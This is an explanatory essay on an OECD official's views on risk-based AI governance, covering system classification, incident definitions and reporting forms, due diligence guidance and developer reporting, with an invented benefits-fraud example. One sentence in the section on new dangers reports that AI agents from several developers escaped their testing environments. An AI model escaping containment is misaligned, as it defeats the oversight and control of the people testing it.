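Russo named disinformation, copyright and jobs as concerns at the World Policy Conference in December 2024. At the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh the same month, she said governments should match AI rules to the risk of each system, judge that risk from evidence of harm, and make it easier for companies to work under several countries' rules at once.

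She relied heavily on OECD tools for classifying AI systems, recording incidents and comparing rules. She has presented this work in public, but she has no author credit on the papers behind it. The forum warns that its captions may contain errors, so they are a more reliable guide to her general meaning than to her exact words.

### Duties in proportion to risk

Russo described a risk-based approach as one that sets duties in proportion to the risk each AI system poses, according to the captions in IGF's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024). Her main example was the EU's AI Act, which has stricter rules for the systems that most threaten safety and fundamental rights. Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, estimated in June 2025 that the Act would not affect 80% to 85% of AI systems, according to IGF's *High-level review of AI governance including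 the discussion* (2025).

Regulators therefore need a way to tell systems apart. Russo cited the OECD's 2022 classification framework. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the framework has 37 criteria in five dimensions. The table applies it to an invented system, software that a city uses to look for fraud in housing benefit claims and that can stop payments without a clerk's approval.

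| Dimension | What it covers | The benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| People and planet | Users, people affected, environmental impact | Low-income families, who can't opt out |
| Economic context | Industry and breadth of use | Public administration in one city |
| Data and input | Where the data come from and how the developer collected them | Personal records of income and rent |
| AI model | How the model works and how the developer built it | A model trained on past fraud cases |
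| Task and output | What the system does and how independently | Finds unusual claims and stops payments by itself |

If the city used the same model only to find duplicate forms, the entries for the model would barely change, but a mistake would waste a few minutes of a clerk's time instead of leaving a family without rent money. Russo called the framework a scoring table, but governments still have to decide what score is too high.

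Governments also run many such systems. On another panel in Riyadh, Russo said that 70% of OECD countries used AI to make their internal operations more efficient and 67% to make services more responsive, but only 30% to make policy more effective, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Revitalizing Trust* (2024). She thought AI could strengthen trust in government, for example by freeing civil servants from routine tasks. But she wanted governments to take particular care in immigration, law enforcement, welfare benefits and fraud prevention.

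In the session on risk, Thomas Schneider, vice-chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, asked who decides what counts as a risk and how much is too much. He said that in Liverpool three fences warn people away from the River Mersey, while in Basel thousands of people swim among the cargo ships every summer and would refuse to obey a ban. They want the government to keep the water clean and make sure that everyone learns to swim. Schneider expected people to accept common rules where they have to trust experts, as with aircraft or AI in heart surgery, but to want to decide for themselves about things closer to their own lives, such as political content made with AI.

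Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the benefits software and still put it in different risk categories. Russo seems to have accepted much of this, since she had just said that rules should allow for local values and institutional history. At the end of the session she called for rules that governments can revise as the technology changes, and for a distinction between advanced AI and everyday AI. Melinda Claybaugh, a policy director at Meta, had made that distinction earlier, when she described countries as converging on safety frameworks for advanced AI but agreeing much less on everyday uses, such as systems that help decide what services people get.

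### Finding out where harm occurs

Russo wanted evidence to inform decisions about which uses are high-risk. She said on the panel about government that people talk a lot about risk "in abstract", and that the OECD had built its AI Incidents Monitor to see where harm actually occurs. The monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is a public website that collects events from news reports.

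To count incidents, the OECD first had to define them. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Under their definition, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which at least one AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. The harm must be one of these:

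- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards. An incident is serious if, for example, it causes a death or serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

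These definitions are broad. A developer that infringes copyright while training a model may cause an incident before anyone uses it. Deliberate misuse also counts, including frauds like the Brad Pitt scam described in the OECD blog post *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. Perset and Aranda let each country decide which incidents are serious. This allows for the differences Schneider described, but it makes counts of serious incidents harder to compare between countries.

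Even with shared definitions, two people can describe the same event very differently, so Perset and colleagues designed a common reporting framework, essentially a standard form. They collected 88 possible criteria from the classification framework, the monitor, the OECD's portal on product recalls and the independent AI Incidents Database. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 that covered important gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

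### One incident, from newspaper to record

Suppose a newspaper reports that the city's benefits software has wrongly stopped payments to 300 families, some of whom are now behind on their rent. The monitor follows news outlets that the OECD considers reputable, based on their web traffic, and it picks up the article. The event is an incident because the families have already lost money. If a clerk had caught the mistake before any payment stopped, the event would have been a hazard.

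The OECD planned in 2025 to classify events from the news under the common framework, and to let other people add to records or submit new ones. A housing charity that knows some of the families could then help to complete this record, in which asterisks mark the mandatory criteria:

| Criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | City software wrongly stops housing benefit |
| Description* | 300 families lost payments after false fraud alerts |
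| How the AI system is related to the incident* | Direct cause |
| Submitter* | Works for a public interest body |
| Supporting material* | Newspaper article, letters to tenants |
| Severity* | Incident |
| Type of harm* | Economic or property; human or fundamental rights |
| Affected stakeholders | General public |
| Industry | Public administration |
| Task of the system | Event or anomaly detection |
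| Autonomy | High, with no human in the loop |
| Link to training data | Blank, because the charity doesn't know |

A government that found dozens of similar records might decide to treat benefits software as high-risk, which is the use Russo had in mind for such records. But the date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional. If submitters leave them out, people may not notice that ten complaints from ten cities concern the same product. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier, and they let authorities require more.

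The monitor's reliance on the news is a bigger limitation. Journalists are more likely to hear about a celebrity deepfake than about a family that never learns why its benefit stopped, and a small local paper may not have enough readers to be included in the monitor. Countries with little independent press will look safer than they are. The monitor is good evidence that a kind of harm happens but weak evidence of how common it is, and it can't show how often a type of system fails. If it held 500 incidents involving chatbots and five involving benefits software, chatbots could still be the safer of the two, because many more people use them. Perset and colleagues expected open submissions to make the data more representative.

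The purpose of a reporting system also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews the research, which generally supports incident reporting but contains proposals with different and even conflicting goals. The OECD wants its framework to work for both voluntary and mandatory reporting. A company may be much less frank if a regulator can punish it for what it reports.

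New dangers may have no record of past harm. In December 2026, after AI agents from several leading developers had escaped their testing environments, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) warned that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. It recommended making society more resilient even where nobody can estimate the probabilities. Past incidents therefore can't be the only basis for deciding what is high-risk, though hazard reports can give some early warning. This is compatible with Russo's position, since she never said that governments should wait for certainty.

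### Helping companies to follow several sets of rules

Russo also worried about fragmentation, because companies that work across borders pay more to comply when countries regulate AI differently. She doubted that full harmonisation was achievable, or perhaps even desirable. She preferred interoperability, in which countries keep their own rules but companies can see where the requirements overlap.

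Russo said that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, so they at least concern the same thing. Differences in other terms still cause problems. To the OECD, deploying a system means making it available for use, whereas under the AI Act a deployer is an organisation that uses one. The company that sells the benefits software therefore deploys it in the OECD's sense, but the city using it is the deployer under EU law.

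The OECD next compared frameworks for how companies should manage AI risk. Its *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) found that all the frameworks analysed followed a similar, and sometimes functionally equivalent, process. Broadly, a company defines the system and its context, assesses the risks, treats them, and governs the whole process through monitoring, documentation and consultation. Treating a risk means preventing it, reducing it or stopping the activity that causes it. The main American framework uses the term "manage" for much the same step.

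At the forum in 2024, Russo said that the OECD would have guidance on due diligence ready the following year. Due diligence is the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm linked to its activities and its business partners. Two OECD committees approved the text in January 2026, and the OECD (2026) published it as the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It is voluntary and has six steps, which the seller of the benefits software might follow like this:

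1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management, by making a senior manager answerable for the product.
2. Identify and assess harm, by checking which families the software is most likely to flag wrongly.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harm, by requiring a clerk's approval before any payment stops.
4. Track the results, by checking whether wrongful stops become rarer.
5. Communicate what it has done, to the city and to tenants.
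6. Provide or help with a remedy, by working with the city to repay the families.

Russo had said the guidance would apply along the whole value chain, including investment and data labelling, and it does. It covers suppliers of data, money and computing power, the companies that build and run AI systems, and ordinary businesses that use them. It leaves out mining and the manufacture of hardware components, for which the OECD has separate guidance.

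For each step, a table lists related provisions in other frameworks. A seller with customers in the EU and South Korea can look up step 2 and find Article 9(2) of the AI Act next to Articles 32, 33 and 35 of Korea's AI Basic Act. This is useful, but less than Russo had described when she said companies would learn what complying with one requirement meant for complying in another jurisdiction. The OECD warns that the tables don't establish equivalence and that companies should not use the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance, so the seller would still need a lawyer in each country.

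Claybaugh complained in June 2025 about the "incredible proliferation" of frameworks, principles and codes, and asked institutions to connect the existing ones. The OECD could fairly say it was trying to do this, and Russo had insisted that the guidance would not be yet another framework for companies to comply with. Still, the table for step 1 lists 18 other frameworks, and a company that wants to follow the OECD's six steps has to read the guidance too. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a blog post on OECD.AI, acknowledges that the surge in frameworks complicates matters for companies. The OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help them compare national frameworks with the guidance, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) by AusNCP, Australia's contact point for responsible business.

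Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024) argues that making frameworks interoperable is worthwhile only if their requirements are good. Trade unions and campaigners have a similar objection to the due diligence guidance. To keep the text from going out of date, the OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach, which leaves each company to identify its own priorities. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, said in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance failed to deliver on its potential. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the text didn't identify AI's many human and environmental risks, though its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* still calls the guidance a useful resource.

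The objection is partly fair, given Russo's own emphasis on evidence. The OECD had been collecting incidents for years and could have used them to say which risks companies should look at first, but its guidance lists incident databases among the sources companies can consult. The guidance does include examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, and the OECD says it gives fuller advice than most of them on consulting affected people and providing remedies.

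### Asking AI developers to report

Russo also cited the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced the voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 asked the OECD to help monitor. Developers use the OECD's reporting framework, launched in February 2025, to describe how they apply the code. Companies outside the G7 can take part. The first 20 reports appeared on the OECD's website in April 2025.

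In June 2025 Russo said the reports mattered because companies had to show what they were doing, not just commit to principles, and that governments and other companies could learn from them. She also noted that the framework covers benefits as well as risks, and that some companies had described projects with governments and civil society to spread the use of AI.

The report on these submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers topics including risk management, governance, safety research and ways of marking AI-generated content. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole, according to Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Few others had adopted tools such as watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content.

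Yoichi Iida, a former Japanese official who chaired the June session, said the company reports were a little difficult to read and understand. That is a weakness in a scheme meant to inform the public. The reports are also voluntary and written by the companies themselves, so a developer with poor practices can describe them generously or not report at all. The policies that governments report to OECD.AI have the same basic problem.

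Russo also wanted more countries involved. She noted that six members of the Global Partnership on AI, including India, Brazil and Senegal, were outside the OECD, and she expected the membership to grow. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official on the same panel, was more concerned with what members would get. He said a few companies and countries held the real power in AI, and he asked for affordable computing, training data in more languages and help with building skills. India can ask for these at the OECD's meetings, but taking part doesn't guarantee any of them.

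### Who wrote what

Perset and Aranda, Russo's colleagues in the AI division, are the people the OECD credits most often for this work:

| Publication | Credited authors |
|---|---|
| Common guideposts, 2023 | The OECD, with no individuals in the catalogue entry |
| Incident definitions, 2024 | Perset and Aranda |
| Incident reporting framework, 2025 | Perset, Aranda and Bénédicte Rispal |
| Report on the Hiroshima submissions, 2025 | Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito |
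| Due diligence guidance, 2026 | The OECD, with no staff named in the foreword |

The acknowledgements of both incident papers name dozens of people, but not Russo. The foreword to the due diligence guidance credits an expert group of more than 100 people, and two committees and their working parties. These credits do not connect Russo, Perset or Aranda to the text of the guideposts or the guidance.

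The OECD does name Russo when she leads a project, as it did in its EU review. She may still have commented on drafts or helped with the due diligence work. She told the forum that "we are currently carrying out" that work, but "we" could easily have meant her division.
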